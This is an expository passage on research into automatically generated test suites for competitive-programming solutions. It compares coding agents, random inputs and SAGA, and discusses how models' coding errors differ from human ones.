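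Coding agents can write strong tests without seeing any faulty programs. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, five agents each received the problem statement and one correct human solution, and wrote up to 50 inputs per problem. Their tests caught between 91.9% and 93.2% of 26,682 human submissions that AtCoder had rejected, excluding those that failed only because of the time limit. The same number of random inputs caught about 83%, and the official tests caught 93.6%.

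The researchers also used 41 Codeforces problems newer than the model's training data, with 63 model-written programs that passed the sample tests but contained bugs. Claude Code's tests caught 95.2% of these programs, and tests made with the CodeContests+ method caught 80.9%. These rates are relative, because the pool contains only programs that at least one of the compared methods caught.

The agents could still run code and revise their work. In a related comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro caught 66.5% of 62 buggy programs when it wrote its tests in a single reply, and 90.3% when it worked as an agent. Feedback from running code may therefore matter more than having a particular program to write tests against. Both experiments leave out time-outs, so they don't show whether the same is true for slow programs.

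Writing tests without targeting a particular program is also cheaper when there are many programs to judge, because the same tests can be run on all of them. UOJ-Bench estimates that attacking every full-score submission on the UOJ site individually would cost $100,000 a year.

### Human errors and model errors

A test suite built around known faults may miss other kinds of fault. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that tests based on models' errors miss many of the errors that people make. They found that suites built mainly from model-generated data missed far more bugs in human programs than in model-written ones. When they plotted the errors by similarity, the models' errors clustered tightly and the human errors were widely scattered.

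When model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests were submitted to LeetCode, the site rejected 20% of those for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. This shows that LiveCodeBench's tests were weak, but it doesn't show how well they catch human errors, because models had written all the programs.

Their own system, SAGA, learns from people. For each problem, a model studies ten correct human solutions, along with pairs in which a contestant's failed attempt is followed by a corrected one. It then writes scripts that generate inputs, and a correct solution supplies the outputs. The table gives results with 50 tests per problem on 270 recent problems, with an average of 41 incorrect human submissions each. (The problems come from a larger collection that is also called TCGBench but has no connection with the one by Cao and colleagues.)

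| Method | Incorrect programs caught | Problems with every incorrect program caught |
|---|---|---|
| TestChain | 68.31% | 11.88% |
| Random inputs, outputs from a correct solution | 81.07% | 16.72% |
| SAGA, correct human solutions only | 88.00% | 26.05% |
| SAGA, pairs of failed and corrected attempts only | 88.16% | 26.67% |
| SAGA, both | 90.62% | 32.58% |

Using failed human attempts raised the share of faulty programs that SAGA's tests caught by 2.6 points, and the share of problems where the tests caught every faulty program by 6.5 points. When Ma and colleagues removed the failed attempts on Codeforces problems, that share fell from 47.1% to 38.7%, even though they doubled the number of correct solutions. The incorrect submissions include slow programs, whose results aren't reported separately. The failed attempts that SAGA used also seem to come from the same collection as the ones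 its tests had to catch, which would inflate the full system's scores.

The objection applies more strongly to RobustTests and UTGen, which use faults that a model wrote or inserted, than to CodeHacker and CodeContests-O, which work from human submissions.

Tests used only on model-written programs, as in reinforcement learning, don't need to catch errors that only humans make. If models' errors are clustered, a modest number of well-chosen tests might catch most of them. But there are two reasons not to base tests on model errors alone.

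Human and model errors overlap. CodeHacker's tests came from human submissions and also caught bugs in programs written by DeepSeek and Qwen. Tests based on a wider range of human errors may also help as a model improves, because training should remove the model's most common mistakes first and leave ones that the original faulty programs didn't contain.

A model may also be unable to recognise its own mistakes. Ma and colleagues found that models' programs did much better on tests the models had written themselves than on AtCoder's official tests. If a model misreads a problem, it can write a program with that error and tests that don't catch it. Programs rejected by a contest site avoid this problem, whoever wrote them, because the site finds them faulty without relying on the model's judgment.

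Human errors alone aren't enough either, especially for testing speed. In experiments by He and colleagues, the share of failures caused by slow programs was only about half as large for people as for models. A suite built only from human failures would therefore target fewer slow programs, although a model that relies on brute force needs tests that catch them. Adding the model's own slow programs to the targets would help, provided that a large test or a contest site has first identified them as slow.
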